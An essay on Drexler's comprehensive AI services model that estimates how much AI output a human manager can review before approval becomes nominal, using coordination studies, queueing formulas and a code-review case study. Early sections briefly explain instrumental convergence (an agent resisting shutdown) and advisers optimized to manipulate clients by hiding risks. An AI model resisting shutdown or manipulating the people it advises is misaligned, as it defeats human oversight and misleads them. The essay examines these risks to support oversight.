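# Human managers of AI services: how much they can integrate, and when their approval becomes nominal

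## The proposal: bounded AI services under human management

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general capability comes from many separate AI services instead of one general-purpose agent. An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and delivers a result, such as a translated document, a list of faults in a contract or a candidate design for a bridge. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In some proposals for safer AI, human managers decide what such services should do, combine the results and take responsibility for the whole.

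Integration is the work of making separate results function as a whole: fitting them together, settling conflicts, weighing one aim against another and deciding on the overall plan. The integrator is whoever does this, normally a person. The work is easy to overlook. Suppose a company wants to sell a medical device in a new country. One service translates the manual, another drafts the regulatory filing, a third forecasts sales and a fourth proposes a price. Each result can be good on its own and the launch can still fail, because the manual gives a maximum operating temperature that contradicts the filing, or because the forecast assumes a launch date that the regulator's timetable rules out. Someone has to notice the problem, find out which figure is right, decide whether to delay the launch or drop a feature, and then approve or reject the whole plan.

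If results arrive faster than anyone can examine them, a human integrator may keep approving them long after the approvals have stopped making any difference, while the paperwork still looks perfect. Nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, is approval that is recorded but has almost no chance of changing a bad result. How much one person can integrate before this happens is a pressing question for Drexler's model, which mostly leaves it open.

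### Tasks that end

A task is bounded when it has a limited scope and an end point. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system has no further goal once the sentence is done. He describes such work as episodic. An episode is one bounded run of a service, after which the service keeps only what was written down for it. A contract checker that finishes one agreement on Monday starts Tuesday's with no memory of the first, unless a person or another system filed a note. Developers can arrange this deliberately with controls that Drexler lists, such as restarting a system from a saved state, which limits what it retains, or applying one fixed copy of a system to many problems in turn. The project's history then has to be kept outside the services, in written records or in the integrator's memory.

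A bounded AI service can have broad knowledge, because the bound applies to what the service does with that knowledge. A very good translation system, for example, would draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people want texts on all of these subjects translated.

The model gets from bounded tasks to general capability by adding services, including one that develops new services when no existing one covers a request. Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. He also divides the work of running the services into tasks that each have an endpoint: asking users what they want, selecting and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring the quality of the results, and upgrading the systems.

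### Why prefer services to one agent

Much of the safety literature that Drexler was answering pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a goal in the world. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent would have the same intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals. It would have reason to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, explains why an agent with a harmless-sounding goal might resist being switched off.

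Drexler accepts the thesis but notes that it applies only to final goals that concern the future and have no definite end. A system whose whole job is to translate one page would waste effort by gathering resources or securing its own survival, and developers who optimize the system for speed and cost will tend to remove such activity. Drexler also draws on another of Bostrom's theses, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, very high intelligence can go with small, finite goals as well.

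Drexler makes a decent case that a single, properly bounded service gives little cause for this particular worry. His argument covers systems built from services less well, as he acknowledges. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behavior, and that people may well deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as maximizing money. He also expects human organizations that use AI services to pursue resources and power themselves, as they do now. A good part of the risk therefore moves from the individual services to their integration, meaning how people combine them.

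His other main reason for preferring services is that more of their workings are visible. A general agent would need the same functions as a collection of services, but it would combine them in one opaque system, whereas the services are separate parts with known inputs and outputs. Developers can test a part alone, freeze it, or replace it. They can also have several systems make competing proposals and others criticize them. He argues that collusion between proposers and critics becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and varied, with different information and no memory of earlier rounds, because a single honest critic could expose a misleading answer. These methods have real advantages on paper, but they also generate a lot of material, and any person who makes the final judgment has to read some of it.

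Drexler offers the model partly as a description of how AI was already developing and partly as advice to keep developing it that way. Critics reply that unified agents will outcompete collections of services.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

In section 24, Drexler considers whether human involvement slows research and development, and he distinguishes three kinds of involvement. Participation means human action inside the working loop, so the next step waits until a person has acted. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for instance by evaluating how new components perform in applications and directing further research accordingly. Monitoring means observing the process, including its information flows, its resource use and the capabilities of what it delivers, so that people can intervene if something looks unsafe.

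Only participation has to cause delay. Guidance and monitoring can run alongside the loop, so he concludes that even very fast automated research could keep the human roles that matter for safety. For example, a laboratory that removed human sign-off between experiments would give up participation but could keep guidance and monitoring.

The argument covers only basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms, architectures and training methods, whose products need not affect the outside world directly. Section 24 ends by setting applications aside. Drexler notes that applications typically do affect people directly and that many of them will need "extensive human involvement". The integrator in the medical-device company works on an application. She compares the manual with the filing before approving the launch, and the launch can't proceed until she has, so she is participating in exactly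 Drexler's sense. Section 24 therefore doesn't show that human integration of services causes no delay. The delay may be worthwhile, but showing that requires a different argument.

In section 26.7, Drexler sketches a layered system for engineering design. A conversational interface collects the client's informal wishes, and a second layer turns them into technical specifications. Below that, the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass screening and comparison may go into use, and experience in use informs later designs. Through their oversight, people specify what the design is for. If they are removed to save time, the system may quickly produce something nobody asked for. Drexler makes a similar point about biomedical research, where oversight "is part of the task" because decisions on investment, experiments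 on living subjects and clinical use call for strong human oversight, which law and institutional rules typically require anyway.

This seems right, but it shows only that some human contribution is worthwhile, above all in stating aims and judging whether a result meets them. It does not show that the people involved will have enough time to do either properly. In the same passage, Drexler adds that effective oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, since systems can give people what they think they want and still do harm. He compares this to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy.

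### Keeping the strategic decisions

Competition might push people to hand decisions over to AI systems. In section 27, Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading at high frequency, reward speed so heavily that whoever keeps a human in control may lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, are usually less urgent, and often involve ambiguous criteria. People can deliberate slowly over a strategic plan that machines or soldiers then carry out quickly. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for very fast action once certain conditions hold.

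An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its competence and give up little by making the choice themselves. For this reason, Drexler expects senior decision makers to retain their authority unless someone more powerful takes it from them. Handing over decisions at higher and higher levels would bring rising risks and shrinking benefits, at least until there is high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose as people would wish.

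An obvious worry is that the system will slant the options. Section 25 deals with this, and the reasoning is easier to follow in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that the client follows a piece of advice, *V* the expected value of the outcome if the client follows it, and *W* the expected value if the client does not. An adviser that developers optimize for results in the world is optimized for

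*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Whenever *V* is greater than *W*, an adviser can raise this score by giving better advice, which raises *V*, or by making the advice more persuasive, which raises *p*. It could make the advice more persuasive by exaggerating the benefits and hiding the risks. If developers instead optimize the advice only for *V*, the outcome if the client acts on it, then *p* no longer affects the score and manipulation doesn't raise it. Drexler would have such an adviser present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let the client weigh them.

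The reasoning is sound, but it addresses only the incentive to manipulate, not mistakes in the estimate of *V*. Drexler also expects market pressure to create an opposing incentive, because if developers succeed by selling advice, the most appealing advice may sell best regardless of its quality.

### The quick choice from a menu

Also in section 27, Drexler says that human choice need not be slow. A decision maker who is short of time could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice". He means to reassure readers that human authority can survive an emergency.

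If every option on the menu is excellent, a manager's gut choice does no harm. It may also express a real preference, such as for the cheaper plan over the safer one, that no system could have settled for them. But if one option has a hidden flaw, or all of them rest on the same wrong assumption, a manager who has only scanned the menu is very unlikely to notice. Any protection against a bad result comes from the process that produced the menu. The manager is formally in charge in both cases, and an outsider would see the same kind of record, with the options presented, the one selected, a name and a date.

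Drexler is discussing a rare event, a profound surprise that requires rethinking strategy faster than people can think, and he suggests that decision makers could prepare for it by approving flexible plans in advance. The remark may be harmless in that context, but it becomes a problem when applied to ordinary management. A manager who receives results from a dozen services all day can be short of time every day, and then the gut choice becomes the normal way of working. People still formally make the decisions, but they may not in practice. Whether they do depends on quantities that sections 24 to 28 do not estimate, such as how long a proper check takes and how many checks a person can do before the quality drops.

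The model also does not guarantee a human integrator. In section I.5, Drexler observes that combinations of specialized providers can deliver complex services, with some providers aggregating and coordinating the others. In section 13.3, he adds that a fully realized CAIS would include the service of coordinating other services and providing "a seamless interface" to them. So an AI system could fit the manual to the filing, reconcile the dates and hand over a finished launch plan, and the arrangement would still be CAIS. Having a person integrate the results is one way to run the model, but the general case for services does not settle who should do it. Anyone who recommends a human integrator on safety grounds therefore needs a separate argument for that choice.

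### The 2026 version

In January 2026, Drexler returned to the subject in his newsletter, AI Prospects, with *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of essays. By then he could point to AI systems built from several components, and to "agentic" workflows, which he sees more as ways of organizing work on tasks than as agents pursuing their own aims. He asks how people can apply very powerful AI to consequential work without losing control of it, and he proposes copying the way institutions already run large projects.

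In such a project, planning teams produce alternatives, and decision makers compare them and choose. Operational units then carry out tasks with a defined scope and budget, other people watch for problems, and the plan changes in response to results. AI Prospects assigns AI to most of these roles. Several generative models compete to propose plans and criticize one another's. Specialized systems carry out the pieces, each with limited authority and resources, and assessments of the results inform later choices of both means and ends. Humans still choose among the plans, with AI advisers to identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Drexler calls this pattern an agency architecture and argues that its structure can make the whole reliable even if not every component is trustworthy.

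The human role is more definite than it was in 2019. The earlier work gave reasons why senior people would probably keep strategic choices, and the later work makes those choices a step in the workflow that belongs to people. Drexler concedes that no single person understands everything in a large undertaking, but notes that human-built spacecraft still reach the Moon. That is a fair answer to the objection that an integrator must master every detail. But it is an argument from analogy, without measurements of how well people choose among plans made by AI systems. The analogy also has a weak point, because the teams that planned a Moon landing were human and took weeks or months over each alternative, so the people choosing could more or less keep up. Competing models can produce vastly more plans, criticisms and progress reports, while the people choosing have the same working day as before.

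Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described this imbalance in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to choose carefully which sources to spend it on. For an integrator, those sources include the safeguards. A critic system that flags a doubtful assumption saves her time only if she can read and judge the warning in less time than she would have needed to find the assumption. Results, ranked options and warnings all draw on the same few hours, and unless someone decides beforehand how to divide those hours, the order in which the items arrive will determine which ones get her attention.

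## Listing what the integrator has to do

The integrator has to divide the work, specify each piece, carry context from one episode to the next, check that the pieces fit, settle conflicts between aims, decide on the whole, and answer for it. An organization can easily assign only the decision, because that task leaves a signature, and assume that the other six will get done.

A running example helps to keep them apart. A clinic has an online booking system, and one manager is responsible for its releases, the new versions that go live for patients and staff. Eight AI services work on each release:

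- coding, which changes the program
- testing, which runs tests on it
- security, which looks for ways to break in
- privacy, which controls how long the system keeps patients' data
- pricing, which sets fees and deposits
- help texts, which covers instructions and reminders
- translation, which puts those texts into other languages
- reporting, which produces lists and figures for the staff

Each service has its own check, and its output reaches the manager with a pass mark.

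### Two correct outputs and a broken release

Suppose the privacy service adds a rule that strips the patient's name from a booking record 90 days after the appointment. Its check confirms that no older record still has a name. For the same release, the reporting service builds a list of patients who have missed three appointments in the past six months, so that a nurse can phone them. Its check uses sample records that all have names, and the resulting list is correct.

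Together, they keep a patient who missed appointments in January, March and June off the list at the end of June, because only the June record still has her name. The system gives no error message, and the staff could easily take the shorter list for good news.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a version of the same problem in code. One worker speeds up price lookups by keeping a temporary copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another worker, who has not seen this, adds a function that changes many prices at once and writes straight to the database. When this function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program still shows 100 because the copy was not deleted. Each change works alone, and the software that merges them finds no conflict in the text.

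Correct parts can fail to make a correct whole because a check on one part relies on assumptions about the rest of the system. The reporting check relied on old records having names, and the privacy check had no reason to cover who was using those names. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checks on components cannot replace a check on the system.

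Among *n* services there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that may conflict. Eight services have 28 pairs and sixteen have 120, so doubling the services more than quadruples the pairs. These are upper bounds on the number of conflicting pairs, and good interfaces make the actual number much lower. An interface is the agreed boundary between two parts, which fixes what passes across it. If one of the eight services is a translation service that receives only finished texts and returns only translated ones, the manager can ignore most of the seven pairs that include it. She still has to consider how privacy and reporting interact, because they use the same records.

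The bound covers only pairs, but Xia and colleagues point out that a failure may need three or more changes at once, even if every pair works. Suppose the clinic confirms bookings by text messages limited to 160 characters, and the current wording takes 100. The pricing service adds 25 characters about deposits, the help-text service adds 25 about parking, and the privacy service adds a 25-character notice. Any two additions fit, but all three bring the message to 175. Eight services form 56 trios, and nobody will examine them one by one.

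### How often AI systems fail to coordinate

Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems based on large language models (LLMs) work on one job. Researchers call these AI systems agents, but in the coding experiments below each agent had a bounded task, so they are reasonable stand-ins for AI services.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 traces, or logs of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They distinguish 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System design accounts for about 44% of failures, misalignment between agents for about 32%, and poor verification of the result for about 24%. (The figure of 37% for misalignment, which still circulates, comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

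Poor coordination causes about 32% of the failures by the paper's definition. But 13.2 of those percentage points are cases where an agent reasons its way to one action and then takes another, which an agent working alone could also do. Without those cases, the share is about 19%. However, the paper's system-design group covers faults in how people set up tasks and roles, and an integrator would probably count some of those as coordination failures too. An LLM labeled the full set, so the exact percentages are only moderately reliable.

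Researchers measure how much the need to coordinate lowers success by giving the same work to one agent and then to two. Shares of failures do not show this. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but require changes to overlapping code. Two agents, each with one feature, worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent with both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

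Khatua and colleagues also read 50 of the failures by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% came from broken commitments and 26% from breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. Messages reduced overlapping edits but did not raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

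Newer models have the same trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of coding requests and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them. Some pairs require conflicting changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. On these, one agent with both requests succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 16% for two agents unaware of each other. On milder pairs, where the two pieces only have to share an interface, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 57% for the two agents.

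When the single agent failed, it had nearly always written code that did not meet the requirements. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on clashing requests, each half passed its own tests but no way of combining the halves passed the joint tests. This is the published figure closest to the clinic's problem.

All these tasks were designed to produce conflict, so their failure rates are a poor guide to an ordinary week at the clinic. Xia and colleagues also tested real work, using 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Agents redid the changes separately in 834 runs, and only one run had a failure that appeared when the changes were combined. When Xia and colleagues instead constructed tasks in which one change altered something the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed. The near-zero rate for the past changes is limited reassurance, because developers had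 already reviewed those changes and may well have made them compatible. It is still unknown how often unreviewed parallel work clashes, so a manager will have to measure the rate in her own work.

The evidence is also almost all about code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, drew on consultations with companies. It found that organizations often have several agents but, outside coding, rarely connect them deliberately.

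### Dividing the work and specifying the pieces

To divide the work well, the manager has to know which parts of the booking system depend on each other. If nobody thinks about this, the services will get pieces that only look separate. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, found that in hand-built systems the decisive errors cluster in the early steps, where a central orchestrator plans the task and assigns the parts. Reid and colleagues cite a similar result by Barrak, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the errors passed to them.

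Drexler argues that real design work favors fine-grained division into tasks. That may be right for the safety of each service, but each division also creates a boundary that someone has to manage.

The order in which agents work matters, as well as how the work is divided. When Mediratta and colleagues let one agent finish before the other started, success on clashing requests rose from 16% to 54%, with about the same amount of computation. They doubt that turn-taking can work with hundreds of developers, and it surely can't. But a manager with eight services and a few closely linked pairs could run the privacy service before the reporting service, which would take somewhat longer but avoid much of the problem.

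Specifying a piece means stating what the service should deliver and what it may rely on. To do this, the manager must know what the clinic wants, including things so familiar that nobody mentions them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure airport. A booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have forced a question.

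In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured how agents' code suffers when their instructions lack detail. He split each of 51 small programming tasks between two agents and told them to store data in incompatible ways, one in lists and the other in dictionaries (collections of labeled entries). The combined code passed 58% of its tests on average when the agents had full descriptions, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent's pass rate fell from 89% to 56%. The conflicting instructions probably exaggerate the gap between one agent and two, since ordinary services aren't told to disagree.

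His repair experiment, in which a third agent tried to merge the clashing code, is more useful to an integrator. Giving the agent the full specification brought the pass rate to 89%, while a list of the detected conflicts added nothing. At least for code, a good description of how the whole should work seems to help more than a list of clashes. At the clinic, telling both services in one sentence that staff reports look back six months by patient name could have exposed the problem before either service began.

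### Carrying context between episodes

Because episodes are short, the manager has to remember much of the project's history. Eight services with a release every two weeks each go through about 208 episodes a year in total, and only the manager is present for all of them.

Suppose that in March a patient complains that her husband learned of an appointment from a reminder on a shared phone. The manager has the coding service remove the department's name from all reminders. In May the manager asks for clearer reminders, and a new episode of the help-text service puts the name back. The new text is clearer and passes its check, and nothing in the program explains why the name was removed. The manager will stop the change if she remembers the reason, but if she is on holiday or has left, the clinic will repeat its mistake.

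Shared written records can replace much of this memory, depending on what people put in them. On the constructed Django tasks, Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short message describing the other change, which rescued 82% of the runs. That message was complete and accurate, and it described finished work. The records that services write while still working are rarely as complete or accurate.

Mediratta and colleagues tested conditions closer to real ones. Letting the two agents leave messages in a shared file raised success on clashing requests only from 16% to between 20% and 22%. When the researchers also gave each agent the other's request word for word and told them to solve both, success reached 56%. Being able to exchange messages was evidently not enough, and the agents did much better when each knew what the other was trying to achieve.

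In runs where agents took turns, access to a full history of edits raised the share of hand-offs in which one agent overwrote the other's work, from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as existing behavior and built on it. A log of changes leaves out the reasons for them, which matter more for the next episode. A useful entry in the clinic's record would be "Reminders omit the department because families share phones; ask the manager before changing this."

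Records also need upkeep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists stale reads, conflicting writes and unclear ownership among the problems that come with dividing work among agents. Reid and colleagues add that one agent's false statement can enter a shared record and come to be accepted as fact, and they advise marking which entries someone has verified. Keeping records therefore replaces much of the manager's remembering with editing, which is lighter work and which a successor can take over.

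### Checking that the pieces fit

The manager, or whoever designs this check for her, needs to know how people use the whole system and which services share data. If nobody does the check, patients and nurses find the faults.

Software can catch some of these failures. In experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, when the two requests clashed, 98% of the failures in which both halves passed alone also produced a merge conflict, a warning that two edits collide. When the halves only had to share an interface, 53% of the failures merged without warning and broke because the halves did not match on a name or a data format. Only a test of the combined product finds these. Even then, a fault may stay hidden for a while. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that planted faults in messages between agents over 29,000 runs and found that 21% of failures gave no immediate signal.

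Several agents can also talk each other into a wrong result, which Reid and colleagues call false consensus. They cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among the eight services is therefore weak evidence that a release works.

Reid and colleagues use the term "task verification gap" for systems in which each agent's piece is checked but nobody compares the final output with the overall task. The testing service could close much of this gap at the clinic by running every release as a whole overnight. But someone has to tell it to include bookings from five months ago whose names are already gone, because a tester who knows only the specifications of the eight pieces has no particular reason to think of them.

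### Settling conflicts, deciding and answering

Once the manager has found the clash between privacy and reporting, she has to resolve it. She could keep names for six months, limit the list to 90 days, or keep a running count of missed appointments for each patient and strip the names from everything else. The last option still keeps a record of patients' behavior for longer than the privacy rule intended, even though it seems to satisfy both sides. To choose, she has to know how much the nurse's calls help, what the clinic has promised its patients, and what the law requires.

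The experiments provide very little evidence about this task, because Khatua and colleagues and Mediratta and colleagues admitted only pairs of requests that a single program could satisfy in full. When aims really conflict, someone gets less than they asked for, and no test suite can mark the answer right or wrong. If nobody settles the conflict, the outcome will depend on accident. Mediratta and colleagues noticed that agents with access to the edit history succeeded more often when they moved last. At the clinic, patients' privacy could depend on the order in which the services happened to run.

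The manager then decides whether to release the whole, hold it or release part of it. She needs to know what the release is for, which doubts are still open and what the consequences of a delay would be. Eight pass marks do not contain this information. If flu-vaccination bookings open on Monday, she may reasonably accept a clumsy help text but not an unexplained drop in the missed-appointments list. Where nobody makes this judgment, releases go out because all the marks are passes, and the manager's approval is nominal.

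Someone must also answer for the result. Reid and colleagues compare this with a leader's responsibility for a human team, and say that each agent needs an identifiable person who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Dismissal and liability do not deter an AI system. Reid and colleagues also warn that some failures have no single point of origin. The clinic's missing patients are an example, because an inquiry that examined the two services separately would clear both. The manager therefore has to answer for the combination, and to do that honestly she must know what she approved and on what evidence. If nobody has this duty, a patient who complains will receive only eight separate records of work done correctly.

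### Which tasks need a person

A task needs human authority if the answer has to come from someone with the right to commit the clinic. It needs human knowledge if the answer depends on things that people at the clinic know but have not written down. Each time the manager writes down a reason or a requirement, a service can do a little more of the work without her, so a task that needed human knowledge may come to need neither. Better records don't remove the need for authority, because even a complete file on privacy and follow-up calls doesn't give a service the right to choose between them.

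In principle, the tasks in the last two rows of the table need neither, but the failures in planning and combination suggest that current AI systems often don't do them well.

| What the task needs | Task | In the booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority | Settling conflicts between aims | Choosing between shorter data retention and follow-up calls |
| Human authority | Deciding on the whole | Releasing the version, holding it or cutting part of it |
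| Human authority | Answering for it | Explaining a failure to patients and to the clinic's directors |
| Human knowledge | Specifying each piece | Stating what the clinic wants and what each service may rely on |
| Human knowledge | Carrying context between episodes | Recording why reminders omit the department's name |
| Neither, once someone has written down the aims and dependencies | Dividing the work | Planning the pieces and running closely linked ones in sequence |
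| Neither, once someone has written down the requirements for the whole | Checking that the pieces fit | Testing the combined release on realistic old and new bookings |

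## Calculating how much attention the work needs

The clinic's manager can work out in advance whether she has time for the tasks that stay with her. She multiplies the number of outputs she receives in a day by the time a proper check takes, adds the time needed to fit the pieces together, and compares the total with the hours of attention she has available.

### From outputs to minutes

Suppose each of the eight services delivers five outputs on a normal working day, such as a changed booking form, a new deposit rule or a batch of reminders in Polish, for a total of 40. A proper check takes nine minutes on average, and the manager has 360 minutes a day for checking after meetings and phone calls. Her review capacity is the attention available for checking divided by the time one proper check takes, or 360/9 = 40 outputs a day. If the services deliver 80, she can still approve them all that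 day, but she has only 4.5 minutes for each, half the time a proper check takes.

Load is demand divided by capacity. With *n* outputs a day, *t* minutes for a check, *F* minutes for fitting the pieces together and *A* minutes of attention,

load = (*nt* + *F*)/*A*.

A manager can easily set *t* too low. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can review, splits the work on each item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means identifying the kind of statement under review, since a factual report, a forecast and an opinion call for different standards. Judgment is the evaluation itself, and response is whatever must follow, such as writing a reasoned rejection. A manager who times only her reading leaves out the message to the pricing service and the second check when the corrected rule comes back. If she sends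 work back after one check in ten, 40 checks cover only 36 new outputs.

She should time her checks when she isn't in a hurry, because otherwise she may record less time than the work needs. Naito suggests plotting reviewers' daily workload against the errors that surface later, and keeping the workload safely below the point where errors start to rise. A clinic with few recorded errors would need many months of data for that, so timed checks are a more practical start. It also helps to time each service separately, since checking a translated reminder may take two minutes and checking a change to data retention could take half an hour.

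The calculation needs a separate term for the time spent fitting the pieces together. If six of the 28 pairs of services share data closely enough to need ten minutes each every day, *F* is 60 minutes. That leaves 300 minutes for checks, and capacity drops from 40 outputs to 33. With 40 outputs arriving, the load is 420/360, or about 117%.

Sixteen services make 120 pairs. If the same proportion needed attention, the manager would have about 26 pairs to look at, which would take 260 minutes and leave time for only 11 checks. The proportion probably wouldn't stay the same in a well-designed system, but a manager who doubles her estimate when the number of services doubles could be badly wrong.

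### Delays below full capacity

Outputs can wait a long time even if the manager has enough hours for all of them, because they don't arrive exactly when she is free. The simplest formula for this comes from queueing theory. Leave the fitting work aside for now, and write *s* for the average check time, *ρ* for the load and *T* for the average time between an output's arrival and the end of its check. An output that finds *N* others in the system on average has to wait for those and then go through its own check, so *T* = *s*(*N* + 1). Little's law states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each spends there. The arrival rate times *s* is the load, so *sN* = *ρT*. Therefore *T* = *s* + *ρT*, which gives

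*T* = *s*/(1 − *ρ*).

| Outputs a day | Load | Average time until the check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 18 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 45 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 180 minutes |

These are minutes of checking time, so at 95% load the average output waits in the queue for half of the manager's working day. An increase from 36 outputs a day to 38 doubles the delay.

The formula assumes that outputs arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that one person checks every output in order of arrival. It also assumes that many checks are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution). If every check took exactly nine minutes, the average at 90% load would be about 50 minutes instead of 90. If the services all worked overnight and 36 outputs were waiting in the morning, it would be nearly 170. The precise figures therefore matter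 less than the steep rise as load approaches 100%. Above 100%, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. At 80 outputs a day and nine minutes a check, it grows by 40 outputs a day, and after two working weeks it amounts to ten full days of checking.

Checking each output slightly less is tempting because it can greatly reduce delays. Suppose the manager receives 38 outputs a day and shortens each check from nine minutes to eight. By the same formula, the load falls from 95% to 84%, and the average time in the system falls from 180 minutes to about 51. Everyone waiting for a release will notice the improvement, but the lost minute of checking will probably go unnoticed. Standards can slip this way well before the total work exceeds the available hours.

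It therefore makes sense to plan for a load clearly below 100%. At 80%, the manager would use 288 of her 360 minutes. If she spent an hour of that on fitting, she could check about 25 outputs in the remaining time. The choice of 80% depends on a judgment about how much delay the clinic can tolerate, but promising 25 outputs is much safer than promising 40.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

Amdahl's law puts a limit on how much faster the whole job can get. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines that could speed up only part of a calculation. Let *h* be the human share of the original working time and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The job used to take one unit of time and now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*, so the overall gain is

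1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose an employee used to need 45 minutes for each output, 36 to produce it and nine to check it, so *h* = 0.2. A service that produces the output ten times as fast cuts the 36 minutes to 3.6. The total falls to 12.6 minutes, a gain of about 3.6 times. If the service took no time at all, the nine minutes of checking would remain, and the gain would be 1/*h* = 5. In a 360-minute day, the employee can therefore go from eight outputs to at most 40, which is the review capacity calculated above. Running several services in parallel can bring her closer to that limit but can't raise it.

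Making the service twenty times as fast instead of ten raises the gain only from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the check to 4.5 minutes raises it from 3.6 to 5.6. An owner who looks only at outputs per day will prefer the shorter check. That is a real gain if better evidence lets the manager reach the same judgment sooner. If she just stops earlier, part of the speed-up comes from skipping some of the checking.

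### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company that was trying to produce more with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

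Because the developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after starting, and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' cautious main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

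The review trends are simpler, company-wide counts. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at around 50%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

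Because the total grew so much, the percentages hide how the counts changed. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by a factor of roughly 1.7, close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. This is roughly what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful review. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

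Delays followed the same pattern. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, however, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The company had shortened the overall delay by letting more work bypass human review.

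Quality hardly changed on the available measures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These measures are weak evidence that the missing human review had been doing little. The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because more lenient reviewers merge more. Reverts are better evidence, but a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises, because the total number of pull requests is growing fast. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

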